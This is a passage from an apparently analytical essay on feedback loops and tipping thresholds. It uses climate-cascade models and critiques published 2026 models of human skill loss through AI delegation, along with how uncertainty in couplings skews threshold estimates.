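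In *The role of coupling and timescales for interacting tipping elements*, Ritchie, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of a one-way coupling and the speed of the second subsystem. When the coupling was proportional to the first subsystem's state, as it is here, its strength determined which subsystem crossed its threshold first, whatever their speeds. Speed affected which one finished collapsing first. A fast second subsystem could start collapsing after the first but finish before it, while a slow one could still be changing long after the first had settled.

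A slow subsystem can also avoid tipping if the coupling is temporary. Ritchie and colleagues cite the Greenland ice sheet, which sends fresh water into the Atlantic as it melts. The flow depends on the rate of melting, so it largely stops once the ice has gone. If the second subsystem is slow enough, the coupling can push it past its threshold during the first one's collapse without tipping it. The same inverse-square rule applies here as for brief overshoots of a pressure.

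For institutions, this means it matters whether one sector's effect on another is temporary or lasting. A wave of layoffs would burden courts and welfare offices only while it lasted, so a state that changes slowly might withstand it. If the government no longer depended on taxes from wages, the effect would last, and changing slowly would only delay the result.

### Economy, state and culture

No one has measured the jumps or margins for the three sectors, so we can't use the cascade test to reach a conclusion about them. The test still shows what we would need to find out, starting with which sectors could tip alone. A sector can tip alone only if it contains a reinforcing loop that is strong enough by itself, and no sector in the chain model has one.

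The best evidence that a subsystem can tip on its own is for culture. In experiments by Centola and colleagues, a committed minority of about a quarter of the group overturned a convention without outside help. But that convention was a name for a face, and it may be harder to change people's minds about who should raise their children or judge their work.

Brummitt and colleagues connect their model to the economist Timur Kuran's theory of sudden revolutions. In Kuran's theory, people hide their opposition until enough others show theirs, so a small change in private opinion can flip public support. This suggests that politics can tip, though in Kuran's case people gain influence over the state. A loss of that influence would need a different loop, for example one in which a government that has weakened the courts can more easily weaken them further.

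The economy is the most doubtful case of a subsystem that can tip. As more firms automate, their lower prices could put more pressure on firms that still employ people, creating a reinforcing loop. But cheaper AI would also push firms to automate without any such loop, and the loss might then rise smoothly with no threshold.

A sector that can't tip on its own can still pass a collapse from one sector to another. Suppose the economy tips and people's influence there falls by 0.5, while the state only responds in proportion. With the chain model's couplings, this adds 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.28 to the pressure on culture. If culture could have withstood only another 0.2, it tips. This calculation doesn't use the coupling from culture back to the economy, so culture would still tip if that coupling were set to zero, even though the loop gain would fall from 0.504 to zero.

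Firms can probably change faster than states. If a state with c₂ = 0.2 moved ten times as slowly as the economy, it would take roughly 100 of the economy's time units to collapse instead of 10. Elections and courts would look sound for much of that time, and people could easily conclude that the damage was confined to the economy. They would also have ten times as long to save the state.

Culture may change faster than the state in some respects, such as what people read, and more slowly in others, such as what they believe they owe one another. *Memetic Capture* claims that the spiral starts in culture. Even if the media changed before the ministries did, that order alone couldn't establish the claim, because a slow sector can drive a fast one that still finishes changing first.

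Cheaper AI also puts pressure on all three sectors at once, which could produce a quasi-cascade, where uncoupled sectors tip at different times because their thresholds differ. In that case, halting the rise in pressure after the economy had tipped would save the other two sectors, but in a domino cascade it would not. If, among countries facing the same AI prices, states lost their dependence on citizens only where the economy had already tipped, that would be evidence of coupling.

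### When coupling protects

The same coupling that spreads a collapse can prevent one. The table gives the pressure at which the second subsystem tips, which Klose and colleagues call its effective tipping point:

| First subsystem | d = 0 | d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, under no pressure | 0.385 | 0.585 | 0.885 |
| Intact, about to tip | 0.385 | 0.500 | 0.674 |
| Just tipped | 0.385 | 0.154 | −0.192 |

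With d = 0.5, the second subsystem can withstand more than twice its usual pressure as long as the first is healthy. If the first tips, the second follows even with no pressure of its own. A public broadcaster that depends on the state might be in this position. A democratic government can protect it from commercial pressure that would otherwise ruin it, but if the government no longer needed its citizens, the broadcaster would fail too.

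An intact subsystem can reverse the collapse of one it is coupled to. At c₂ = 0.1, a second subsystem that has tipped stays tipped if it is isolated. If it is coupled to an intact first subsystem with d = 0.5, the total pressure on it is −0.4, which is enough to restore it.

Coupling in both directions can protect both subsystems. If d is 0.2 each way and pressure rises equally on both, they tip together at a pressure of 0.506 instead of 0.385. The loop gain between them is exactly 1 at that point, so in this symmetrical case it does locate the threshold for joint collapse.

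All this protection depends on which neighbour state gives zero coupling. Klose and colleagues use ½d(x₁ + 1) instead of dx₁, so an intact neighbour under no pressure has no effect and the protection disappears, although the critical d in the first example changes only from 0.16 to 0.17. The choice is a claim about whether a healthy state actively supports a free culture or merely refrains from damaging it.

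With negative coupling, by contrast, a loss in one sector makes another safer. For example, people who lose their jobs to AI might guard their political rights more closely. Klose and colleagues found that a negative coupling in a one-way chain of three subsystems stopped the collapse from spreading to all three.

In a two-way pair, a single negative coupling can have the opposite effect. With coefficients of 0.2 from the first subsystem to the second and −0.2 back, both tip when each is under a pressure of only 0.2. The intact second subsystem adds pressure to the first, which tips and then adds enough pressure to the second to tip it too. Klose and colleagues use this case to suggest that the Greenland ice sheet and the Atlantic overturning circulation could both tip before reaching their separate thresholds. The early collapse again depends on where the coupling is set to zero. With the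 ½d(x + 1) form, the first subsystem doesn't tip until its pressure reaches about 0.40. If couplings of opposite sign are strong, the pair may have no stable equilibrium and cycle between collapse and recovery, so a sector that had regained its influence could lose it again without new outside pressure.

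## Checking thresholds claimed in published models

In 2026, several research groups published models in which people lose skills or knowledge as they rely more on AI, and the loss becomes severe past a threshold. Readers can check such a threshold from the published equations by asking four questions.

- *Is the loop closed in the equations?* A diagram can include an arrow that the equations lack. To find out, write down the *Jacobian*, a table of how a small change in each variable affects the rate of change of every variable. If an entry along the loop is zero, the loop gain is zero too.
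- *Did the authors derive the threshold or read it off a curve?* To derive it, they have to solve for the point where an equilibrium disappears or loses stability. Reading it off usually means taking the steepest point of a graph, but smooth curves have steepest points too. The saturating model with k = 1.5 has one at a pressure of 0.20, although it has no threshold.
- *Which parameter does the threshold concern?* A critical level of AI capability may hold only for one starting state or one set of other values.
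- *Which part has data behind it?* Evidence for one arrow is not evidence for the loop.

### An AI capability of 0.85

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model a loop between skill and delegation:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta HD$$

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = D(1-D)\,\big[\gamma(K-H) + \delta D\big]$$

H is human capability (from 0 to 1), D is the share of tasks that people delegate, and K is AI capability. People learn by practising, at a rate set by α, and forget as they delegate, at a rate set by β. The small constant ε lets them relearn a skill from nothing. They delegate more when AI is better than they are (γ) and when others delegate (δ). The paper's main claim is that human capability collapses abruptly once K passes about 0.85.

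Delegation erodes skill, and people whose skill has fallen further behind AI delegate more, so the loop is closed and reinforcing. But consider the *autonomous state*, in which people have full capability and delegate nothing (H = 1, D = 0). The Jacobian there is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -\alpha(1+\varepsilon) & -\beta \\ 0 & \gamma(K-1) \end{pmatrix}$$

The entry −β is the effect of delegation on capability. With the supplement's baseline rates (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5, ε = 0.01), permanently delegating 1% of tasks lowers capability by about 0.6%. The zero entry is the effect of capability on delegation. Every term on the right-hand side of the second equation contains the factor D, so if nobody delegates, a small loss of capability doesn't make anyone start. The loop gain is the product of the two effects, −0.6 × 0, which is zero.

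Small disturbances therefore grow or shrink at the two rates on the diagonal. The first is always negative. The second, γ(K − 1), becomes positive at K = 1, where the autonomous state loses stability in a transcritical bifurcation. Park and colleagues derive this correctly. Neither rate contains β, so this threshold would be the same if people never forgot anything. It is the point where AI becomes better than a fully competent person, and it does not depend on the loop between skill and delegation.

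As in the saturating model at x = 0, the loop can still do harm when its local gain is zero, because it acts once delegation is under way. At K = 0.85, the equations have an unstable equilibrium at a capability of 0.94 and a delegation rate of 0.09. A society with lower capability and more delegation than this ends up fully dependent, partly because people copy one another. Even with β set to zero and full capability, delegation would spread to everyone if it started above 15%. Forgetting makes it easier for delegation to spread.

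The value of 0.85 comes from a simulation with random noise and occasional AI failures. It starts 100 simulated people at a capability of about 0.8 and a delegation rate of about 0.1, runs for 200 steps and averages their capability over the last 20. That average stays above 0.80 for K below 0.80, then falls to 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at K = 0.90 and 0.05 at K = 0.95. Park and colleagues define the threshold as the value of K at which the average falls fastest. In the printed equations, the only stable states for K below 1 are full capability and zero capability. An average of 0.59 therefore suggests either that people were split between the two states or that capability was still collapsing when the run ended.

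They explain the gap between 0.85 and 1 by noise, which can push people into dependence before the autonomous state loses stability. But their supplement reports a threshold of 0.85 ± 0.03 for the equations without noise as well, so noise can't be the main reason. The starting point is a better explanation. With the baseline rates and no noise, the printed equations give these results:

| Starting capability and delegation | AI capability above which people become dependent |
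|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.10, as in the simulation | about 0.75 |
| 0.95 and 0.02 | about 0.96 |
| almost exactly 1 and 0 | 1 |

The simulation's higher figure must come partly from features that the printed equations leave out, such as the AI failures. Another is "scope", the share of tasks that AI can perform, which Park and colleagues set to 0.7. A reader therefore can't reproduce 0.85 from the printed equations.

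The starting state also affects the threshold more than the reported uncertainty suggests. Park and colleagues varied five parameters, including scope and the rates of learning and forgetting, and found thresholds from 0.82 to 0.92. They call this range robust, but it doesn't include the effect of changing the starting state, which moves the threshold from 0.75 to 0.96 in the table. For three of the five parameters, the range of thresholds doesn't contain the baseline result of 0.855. According to the supplement, the ranges come from an earlier set of runs with different baseline values.

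### A boundary instead of a critical value

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, analyse a similar loop and derive mathematically what Park and colleagues found by simulation. A learner's skill grows with practice and decays with delegation, and the learner delegates more when AI does better work. If the amount of delegation is fixed, skill always settles at one level, but if delegation responds to performance, there are two stable outcomes, high skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation.

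In the model, a single curve provably separates the starting points that lead to dependence from those that don't. The curve passes through an unstable equilibrium where the learner is exactly as good as the AI. In the default example, AI skill is 0.5 and the learner delegates a third of the tasks at that point. The less skill a learner starts with, the less they can delegate before sliding towards dependence. As AI skill rises, the curve moves so that more starting points lead to dependence.

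The proof also shows that every starting point lies on the boundary for some level of AI skill. That critical level is low for a beginner who already delegates a lot and high for an expert who delegates little, so a single number such as 0.85 could at best describe one group of people at one time. No data yet support Huang and Vishnoi's boundary, and they chose their equations partly because they could solve them. They propose testing it by giving learners occasional tasks without AI, estimating the boundary from the results, and checking whether people who start on opposite sides of it diverge.

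### Where GPT-4 falls

To compare real AI systems with the threshold, Park and colleagues divide an AI model's score on each of four tests by that of human experts, cap each ratio at 1 and average the results. The tests cover general knowledge, coding, medicine and law.

| AI model | Average ratio | Compared with 0.85 | Compared with 0.82 to 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.57 | below | below |
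| GPT-4, with a disputed bar exam score corrected | 0.83 | below | inside |
| GPT-4, as first reported | 0.86 | above | inside |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 0.94 | above | above |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.96 | above | above |

Whether GPT-4 had crossed the threshold in March 2023 depends on how well it did on one law exam, which is disputed. If the exam ratio is the right measure of K, neither that dispute nor the choice of threshold within the paper's range changes the result for later models.

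That condition is doubtful. Because of the cap, the average can never exceed 1, so no AI system could pass the threshold that Park and colleagues actually derived. The equations also subtract H from K, which makes sense only if both use the same scale. K is a fraction of expert performance on professional exams, but when Park and colleagues fit the first equation to school tests, H is a fraction of a fitted maximum score. The average student in 2003 is at 0.64 on that scale. Someone who starts at 0.64 would become dependent at a lower K than someone who starts at 0.80 and delegates the same amount. Park and colleagues acknowledge that exam scores may overstate what AI can do at work, and they treat their ratios as upper bounds.

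### What the skill data support

The forgetting rate β is the parameter with the most evidence behind it. Park and colleagues estimate it in four domains by assuming that skill decays exponentially:

$$\beta = -\frac{\ln(1-\text{decline})}{\text{time}}$$

| Domain | Decline | Exposure | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics with GPT-4 | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Colonoscopy with AI | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week |
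| Navigation with GPS | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month |
| Flying with autopilot | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month |

Each row uses one observation to calculate one parameter, so the model always matches that observation. Park and colleagues point out that this leaves zero degrees of freedom. The quality of the observations also varies. The navigation figure is an interpretation of a correlation between GPS use and spatial memory. The aviation figure is the share of pilots who failed certain tasks, treated as the percentage by which skill had declined. The school figure is much stronger because it comes from a randomised experiment. Students who had a version of GPT-4 designed to give hints instead of answers showed no significant loss.

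All four domains concern the effect of delegation on skill. To establish a loop, researchers would also have to show that people who lose skill delegate more as a result, and by how much. Park and colleagues offer some indirect support, such as evidence that less experienced programmers accept more of an AI assistant's suggestions. But experience differs between people for many reasons, and the comparison doesn't follow anyone whose skill fell.

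The largest data set comes from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. Park and colleagues fit their model to 102 mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three parameters, it explains 94.6% of the variation. A model of exponential decline explains 96.1% with 16 parameters, and separate straight lines for each country explain 98.1% with 30. On the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, their model scores 521, against 547 for exponential decline and 541 for the straight lines (lower is better).

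This comparison probably makes the model look better than it is. An equation for the rate of change needs a starting level for each of the 15 countries, and those levels aren't among the three parameters. Most of the variation in such data is between countries, so a model that starts each one at the right level will explain much of it. On the OECD average alone, where the starting level matters less, the model's advantage over a smooth logistic decline is small (1.7 points on a similar measure, the Akaike information criterion).

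More importantly, even a perfect fit couldn't show whether the threshold is 0.85, 1 or absent, because the fit leaves out the feedback from skill to delegation. It uses only the first equation, with each country's internet adoption in place of delegation, so skill can't affect adoption and K doesn't appear. With delegation supplied from outside, the equation has one stable level of skill for each level of delegation and therefore no tipping point.

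Newer scores can test the fitted equation. The OECD average in mathematics was 472 in 2022 and, according to The Indian Express' *Math and reading scores fall to record lows*, 463 in 2025. If the fitted rates are per year and adoption was between 90% and 100%, the equation predicts a fall of about 4 to 6 points over those three years, compared with an actual fall of 9. The equation has no collapse in it, so this gap is not evidence that one has begun. Schools also changed in many other ways over the period.

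The 2025 data on AI use have the same limitation. Qazinform's *PISA 2025* reports that students who did not use AI chatbots for schoolwork generally scored higher in science than those who did. Chatbots may have weakened users' skills, or weaker students may have turned to chatbots. Each explanation supports a different arrow of the loop, so researchers would need to follow the same students over time to tell them apart.

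In their abstract, Park and colleagues describe the model as validated against the PISA data. They are more careful in their discussion, where they write that current evidence supports the decay rates but not the structural predictions, which are the two stable states and the critical threshold. They want readers to treat 0.85 as a hypothesis derived from the model until long-term studies test those predictions.

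### How irreversible the dependence is

The paper also claims that lost capability is practically impossible to recover. The supplement estimates that people who had lost all capability would need about 2,000 time units without AI to get back to half of it. The printed equation gives a much shorter time. With no delegation, it becomes

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)$$

and going from H = 0 to H = 0.5 takes

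$$\frac{1}{\alpha(1+\varepsilon)}\,\ln\frac{0.5+\varepsilon}{0.5\,\varepsilon} \approx 92$$

time units with the baseline values. The supplement's 2,000 equals 1/(αε), which reflects only the very slow initial rate of learning. In the equation, learning speeds up as skill returns. The main text gives a recovery time of 78 for the same ε in a separate analysis.

Under full delegation, capability falls from 1 to 0.5 in 23 time units, so recovery takes about four times as long as the loss. That ratio doesn't support the paper's statement that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries to recover. People stay dependent in this model because they keep delegating while AI is better than they are, and they would relearn if something made them practise.

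According to the paper, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI preserves "92% more capability" at K = 0.9. In absolute terms, capability at the end of the run is 0.305 instead of 0.159, so people who start at about 0.8 still lose roughly 60% of their capability.

### A bifurcation that the equations don't have

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, claim a threshold for u, the degree to which people hand their thinking to AI, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their variables are human cognition H, the quality of the shared stock of data Q, and the capability of AI models M. In the paper's diagram, cognition improves data, data improve models, and models affect cognition. Above a critical value of u, a healthy equilibrium supposedly loses stability in a transcritical bifurcation, and the system moves to a degraded state.

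With the paper's own formulas for AI-generated content inserted, and with p and q standing for products of its constants, the equations are

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = a(1-u) - buH + r_H$$

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = cH - puM + r_Q$$

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = eQ - quM + r_M$$

The letters a to q are positive constants, and the three r terms are outside help such as education, data curation and technical innovation. For any fixed u, the equations are linear, so the Jacobian is the same everywhere:

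$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -bu & 0 & 0 \\ c & 0 & -pu \\ 0 & e & -qu \end{pmatrix}$$

The two zeros in the top row mean that neither data quality nor model capability affects human cognition. The loop in the diagram is therefore open in the equations, and its gain is zero. The only closed loop between variables connects data and models, and it is balancing because better data make better models, which produce more AI content, which lowers data quality.

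The growth rates of small disturbances are −bu and the two solutions of

$$\lambda^2 + qu\,\lambda + epu = 0$$

Both solutions of a quadratic of this form have negative real parts if both coefficients are positive. The coefficients are positive for every u above zero, so the equilibrium is stable at every positive level of offloading. A transcritical bifurcation also needs two equilibria, but a linear system with a nonzero determinant has only one. At u = 0 there is no equilibrium, because cognition grows without limit.

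An example with every constant set to 1 and no outside help makes this concrete:

| Offloading u | Cognition and data quality | Model capability | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 90 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 2.2 |

More offloading does make everything worse, which is the paper's main concern. But the decline is smooth, and the system recovers from disturbances faster as u rises, whereas it would recover more slowly as it neared a transcritical bifurcation. The table also suggests that low offloading looks like a separate regime of endless growth in the paper's simulation because the run ends too early. At u = 0.01, cognition would settle at 99, but only long after a run of 50 time units had ended.

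Wu and colleagues read the critical value off a graph, at what they call the maximal gradient change in Q. In their equations, the equilibrium value of Q is a constant plus a term proportional to 1/u. This curve is steepest at the smallest u, and its gradient also changes fastest there. Their method would therefore select the smallest u plotted, whatever the range, unless something else in the simulation, such as a short running time, changed the curve's shape.

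One possible escape is that the variables can't be negative. Cognition and model capability stay at or above zero for every u up to 1, but the formula for data quality can drop below zero if r_M is large enough:

$$Q^* = \frac{1}{e}\left[\frac{q\,(cH^* + r_Q)}{p} - r_M\right]$$

If a simulation then holds Q at zero, model capability settles at r_M/(qu), and data quality stays at zero because AI content degrades it faster than people improve it. This boundary state is stable and exists only where the formula gives zero or less. On the other side of the crossing, Q = 0 isn't an equilibrium, because data quality would rise from there. So there is one equilibrium on each side, and the graph has a kink where they join, but no equilibrium loses stability.

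The equilibrium formulas also contradict Wu and colleagues' suggestion to raise r_M to improve model capability. Data quality can stop changing only when puM = cH + r_Q, which fixes M independently of r_M. In the long run, more innovation leaves model capability unchanged and lowers data quality by r_M/e.

Closing the open loop would not necessarily create a threshold. If people offload more as AI models improve, then better cognition leads to better data, better models, more offloading and finally worse cognition. That loop has one minus sign and is balancing, so it might oscillate but wouldn't tip. To tip, the model would need an assumption like that of Park and colleagues, that people offload more as their own ability falls. Wu and colleagues present their model as conceptual and don't claim to have validated it with data. Still, one of their testable predictions is a sharp change at the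 critical u, whereas their printed equations produce a smooth one.

### A fold that depends on a ratio

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, do derive their thresholds. They model *fluid intelligence* X, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and *crystallised intelligence* Y, the knowledge a person has built up. Both use a scale like that of IQ tests, with an average of 100. Without AI, each supports the other:

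$$\frac{dX}{dt} = 8.37 - 0.244\,X + 0.125\,Y, \qquad \frac{dY}{dt} = 2.13 - 0.155\,Y + 0.161\,X$$

A lasting one-point gain in knowledge raises reasoning by 0.51 points, and a lasting one-point gain in reasoning raises knowledge by 1.04 points. The loop gain is the product of these two effects, 0.53. Because it is below 1, the equilibrium at X = 87.7 and Y = 104.5 is stable.

This gain explains another number in the paper. Jolakoski and colleagues find that if AI weakens people's ability to maintain their reasoning but helps them turn reasoning into knowledge, both abilities end up higher only if the proportional help is more than 1.89 times the proportional harm. That threshold is 1/0.53, because the help reaches reasoning only after a trip round the loop, which multiplies it by 0.53.

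For the fold, they assume that AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge. The size of the effect depends on R, the ratio of machine capability to a combined human score:

$$\text{contribution} = 0.161\,\left(1 - 1.5\,\frac{R^4}{1+R^4}\right)$$

The fraction is about 8% at their estimate of AI's present level (R = 0.54) and reaches 50% when machines and people are equal. Machine capability is partly an outside quantity, K₀, and partly rises with human ability. As K₀ increases, people's scores fall, until the stable equilibrium meets an unstable one in a saddle-node bifurcation at K₀ = 11.98. Jolakoski and colleagues found this point by solving the equilibrium equations together with the condition that the Jacobian's determinant is zero. The calculation is correct, and the loop gains at the fold show where the instability comes from:

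| Loop | Gain at the fold |
|---|---|
| Knowledge supports reasoning, which supports knowledge | 0.19 |
| Less knowledge raises R, which weakens learning | 0.46 |
| Less knowledge weakens reasoning, which raises R and weakens learning | 0.35 |
| Total | 1.00 |

All three loops pass through knowledge, so their gains add, here to 1. The original loop of mutual support has weakened from 0.53 to 0.19. The other 0.81 comes from the assumption that AI does more damage as people fall further behind it. If AI's influence depended only on outside machine capability, the equations would be linear at each level of K₀, the loop gain would stay below 0.53, and there would be no fold.

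That assumption may be reasonable, since less capable people may lean more on AI. But nobody has measured the relationship, let alone established that it follows a fourth power. The factor of 1.5 is also a choice, and it means that sufficiently advanced AI would make reasoning reduce knowledge. With the other effects switched off, the fold requires a factor of at least 1.234, so AI that only cancelled reasoning's contribution to knowledge wouldn't produce one.

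Even this minimum depends on Jolakoski and colleagues' assumption that a constant input, unrelated to reasoning, provides 13% of what it takes to maintain knowledge. They explain that data on ageing determine the equilibrium but not that share. If the share were 30%, the minimum factor would be 1.866, and there would be no fold at a factor of 1.5.

The AI side of the calibration uses a leading AI model's scores on ten abilities. Jolakoski and colleagues exclude sight and hearing and assign the other eight to reasoning or knowledge, which gives a machine capability of 51.9. Moving two memory scores from knowledge to reasoning would raise it to 62.9, and leaving them out would raise it to 68.8. These increases of 11 and 17 points are about as large as the distance to the fold, which is 12 points of K₀.

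The fold also lies where the human scale has little meaning. Reasoning has fallen to 51 there, and knowledge to 33, which is more than four standard deviations below average. Jolakoski and colleagues restricted their search for cycles to scores between 40 and 140, which they regarded as interpretable, and the knowledge score at the fold is below that range.

### A cycle that needs two reversals

The same model can also produce a repeating cycle through a Hopf bifurcation, but only under different assumptions. First, AI has to reverse the effect of knowledge on reasoning, so that more knowledge leads to worse reasoning. This makes the loop between the two balancing. Second, AI has to make reasoning self-reinforcing instead of self-stabilising, so that a gain in reasoning leads to further gains. Without this second change, each variable would settle by itself, and a balancing loop between two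 such variables can't sustain an oscillation.

Jolakoski and colleagues set the maximum effect of AI on the first coupling to −3.8 times its original strength, and on the second to about twice its original size with the opposite sign. At the bifurcation, the Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.246 & -0.318 \\ 0.330 & -0.246 \end{pmatrix}$$

The self-reinforcement of reasoning (0.246) exactly cancels the damping of knowledge (−0.246), so a disturbance repeats about every 30 years without growing or shrinking. Slightly beyond that point, the system settles into a 31.5-year cycle.

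They found no such cycle when they limited each effect of AI to twice its original coefficient and kept both scores between 40 and 140. In the cycle they did find, knowledge swings between 26 and 61 and reasoning between 9 and 43. No ordinary intelligence test could measure a score as low as 9. They present the cycle as a possibility that the model's structure allows.

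## How errors in couplings become errors in thresholds

The loop gain of the chain model is exactly 0.504 only because its couplings are invented. Measured couplings would each have a margin of error, and the errors would multiply around the loop just as the couplings do. Suppose the best estimates are still 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and each has a *lognormal* error, which means that the true value is as likely to be more than twice the estimate as less than half of it. Suppose also that the log standard deviation is 0.25, which would be very precise for a quantity like this. There is then roughly a two-in-three chance that the true value is within a factor of 1.28 of the estimate, so the coupling from economy to state, estimated at 0.8, probably lies between 0.62 and 1.03.

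### From three errors to one

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the errors add on a log scale. If they are independent, their variances add, and the log standard deviation of the gain is 0.25 × √3, or 0.43. The best estimate, ln 0.504 = −0.685, is 1.58 standard deviations below the threshold at ln 1 = 0, so the chance that the true gain exceeds 1 is 5.7%. If all three errors are perfectly correlated, the log standard deviation is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 and the chance is 18%.

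| Log standard deviation of each coupling | Chance that g > 1, errors independent | Chance that g > 1, errors move together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.004% | 1.1% |
| 0.25 | 5.7% | 18% |
| 0.50 | 21% | 32% |

Errors in the couplings are correlated when they have a common cause. If researchers estimated all three couplings from decades in which people could still resist effectively by striking and voting, and AI has since weakened that resistance, all three estimates are too low. By contrast, if a team uses the wrong scale for one variable throughout, the error cancels out of the loop gain, just as a change of units does.

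If an exact measurement of one coupling confirms the best estimate, the 5.7% chance falls to 2.6%. If it shows that the coupling is 28% stronger, the chance rises to 11%. The average over all possible results is still 5.7%, so nobody can count on a measurement to be reassuring before making it. Which coupling to measure depends on how uncertain each one is. If the log standard deviation of one coupling were 0.50 and the others stayed at 0.25, the chance would be 13%. Confirming the best estimate of the more uncertain coupling would reduce it to 2.6%, while confirming one of the others would reduce it only to 11%.

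The threshold for a single coupling is uncertain too. If the other two estimates are right, the threshold for the coupling from culture to economy is 1/(0.8 × 0.7), or 1.79. Errors in those two estimates give the threshold a 95% range of 0.89 to 3.57, which includes the estimated coupling of 0.9.

In the saturating model, the same error can change whether there is a threshold and whether the loss is reversible. If the best estimate of the reinforcement strength k is 1.8, again with a log standard deviation of 0.25, there is about a 27% chance that k is below 1.54, where society can't tip, and about a 34% chance that it is above 2, where a loss persists after the pressure has gone. The pressure at which society tips is less sensitive to k, falling from 0.154 at k = 1.8 to 0.114 at k = 2.31, one standard deviation higher. An official with these estimates would know fairly well what pressure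 would tip society, if any would, but very little about whether the damage would be reversible.

### Why the range is lopsided

The gain, g, is 0.33 one standard deviation below the best estimate and 0.78 one above it. The amplification, 1/(1 − g), is 1.5 at the lower gain and 4.5 at the higher one, compared with 2.0 at the best estimate. The range extends almost five times as far upwards as downwards. Part of this asymmetry comes from the lognormal error, but even a symmetrical error in g, from 0.29 to 0.72, would give an uneven range of amplification, from 1.4 to 3.6.

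Climate scientists know this effect from Roe and Baker (2007), whose paper is *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Without feedback it would be about 1.2°C. Warming also increases water vapour, melts ice and changes clouds, and if these feedbacks together have a loop gain of g, the warming is 1.2/(1 − g). (Roe and Baker call this quantity the feedback factor f, and use "gain" for the amplification.) A small error in g changes the amplification by

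$$\delta A \approx A^2\,\delta g$$

so at an amplification of 3, the error in g is magnified nine times. With a typical estimate from climate models, g = 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.13, the best estimate of the warming is 3.4°C, and the 95% range runs from 2.0°C to 12.6°C.

All these feedbacks act through temperature, so their gains add, and so do the variances of their errors. In one set of models, water vapour and related effects had a gain of 0.42 ± 0.06, clouds 0.17 ± 0.11, and the reflection of sunlight by ice and snow 0.11 ± 0.06. Clouds contributed most of the uncertainty, although their gain was less than half that of water vapour.

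Roe and Baker went further and concluded that better knowledge of the feedbacks would do little to narrow the range of climate sensitivity. The main objection to this conclusion comes from Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009), who argued in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?* that it resulted from how Roe and Baker measured uncertainty. Roe and Baker used the chance of warming between 4.5°C and 8°C, which stays between 18% and 20% as the standard deviation of the feedback doubles from 0.10 to 0.20. But the chance of landing in a fixed interval is a poor measure of spread. It is zero when there is no uncertainty, and as uncertainty grows it rises, levels off, and then falls because more of the probability lies beyond the interval.

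The chain model behaves the same way. If the log standard deviation of each coupling rises from 0.25 to 0.35, the chance of an amplification between 4 and 10 stays at about 9%, but the one-standard-deviation range widens from 1.5–4.5 to 1.4–13. Hannart and colleagues found that, by ordinary measures of spread, uncertainty in warming shrinks roughly in proportion to uncertainty in the feedbacks, or faster.

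Later assessments support the objection. Roe and Baker expected the next report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to give much the same range as the 2007 report, and it did. But the 2021 report narrowed the likely range from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which the IPCC attributed to better knowledge of climate processes and evidence from past climates. *Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback* (2026) still cites the narrower range. The uncertainty is still lopsided, however, with the IPCC's wider "very likely" range extending 1°C below its best estimate of 3°C and 2°C above it.

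A second criticism concerns the skew itself. Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity*, objected that 1/(1 − g) comes from a linear approximation, which fails near g = 1, where the formula gives its largest values. If the approximation also includes the next term, proportional to the square of the warming, the response can stay finite at g = 1. Roe and Baker (2011), in *Comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity"*, accepted the algebra and used published climate models to estimate the size of that term. They found that it would have to be almost ten times larger to remove much of the skew, and that in several models its sign made the skew worse. Zaliapin and Ghil (2011), in *Reply to Roe and Baker's comment*, disputed Roe and Baker's calculation of the term. They also pointed out that the skew requires a broad, symmetrical error in the feedback, and that an error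 with a long tail towards weak feedback might not produce it.

Roe and Baker seem to have the stronger argument in this second exchange as far as climate is concerned. They could look up the size of the curvature in a dozen simulations, but nobody can do that for lost influence.

High gains are also harder to estimate from data. Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier (2025) generated artificial climate records for the rest of the century in *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow*, and tested how well a statistical method could recover the true sensitivity from them. For low sensitivities, the 5–95% range had narrowed to about 1.2°C by 2100. For a sensitivity of about 5°C, it was still 2.9°C wide, and the central estimate was off by 16%. Much of the warming in a highly sensitive climate arrives slowly, through the deep ocean, so a century of data contains little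 of it.

In the chain model, the feedback has to pass through the state and culture before it returns to the economy. Take two societies with τ = 5 years and gains of 0.504 and 0.95, and put both under a lasting pressure of 0.10:

| Time since the pressure began | Economic loss at g = 0.504 | Economic loss at g = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.064 | 0.065 |
| 25 years | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| eventually | 0.20 | 2.0 |

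After five years, no realistic survey could tell these societies apart, although one of them is heading for a loss ten times as large.

### A coupling whose sign is in doubt

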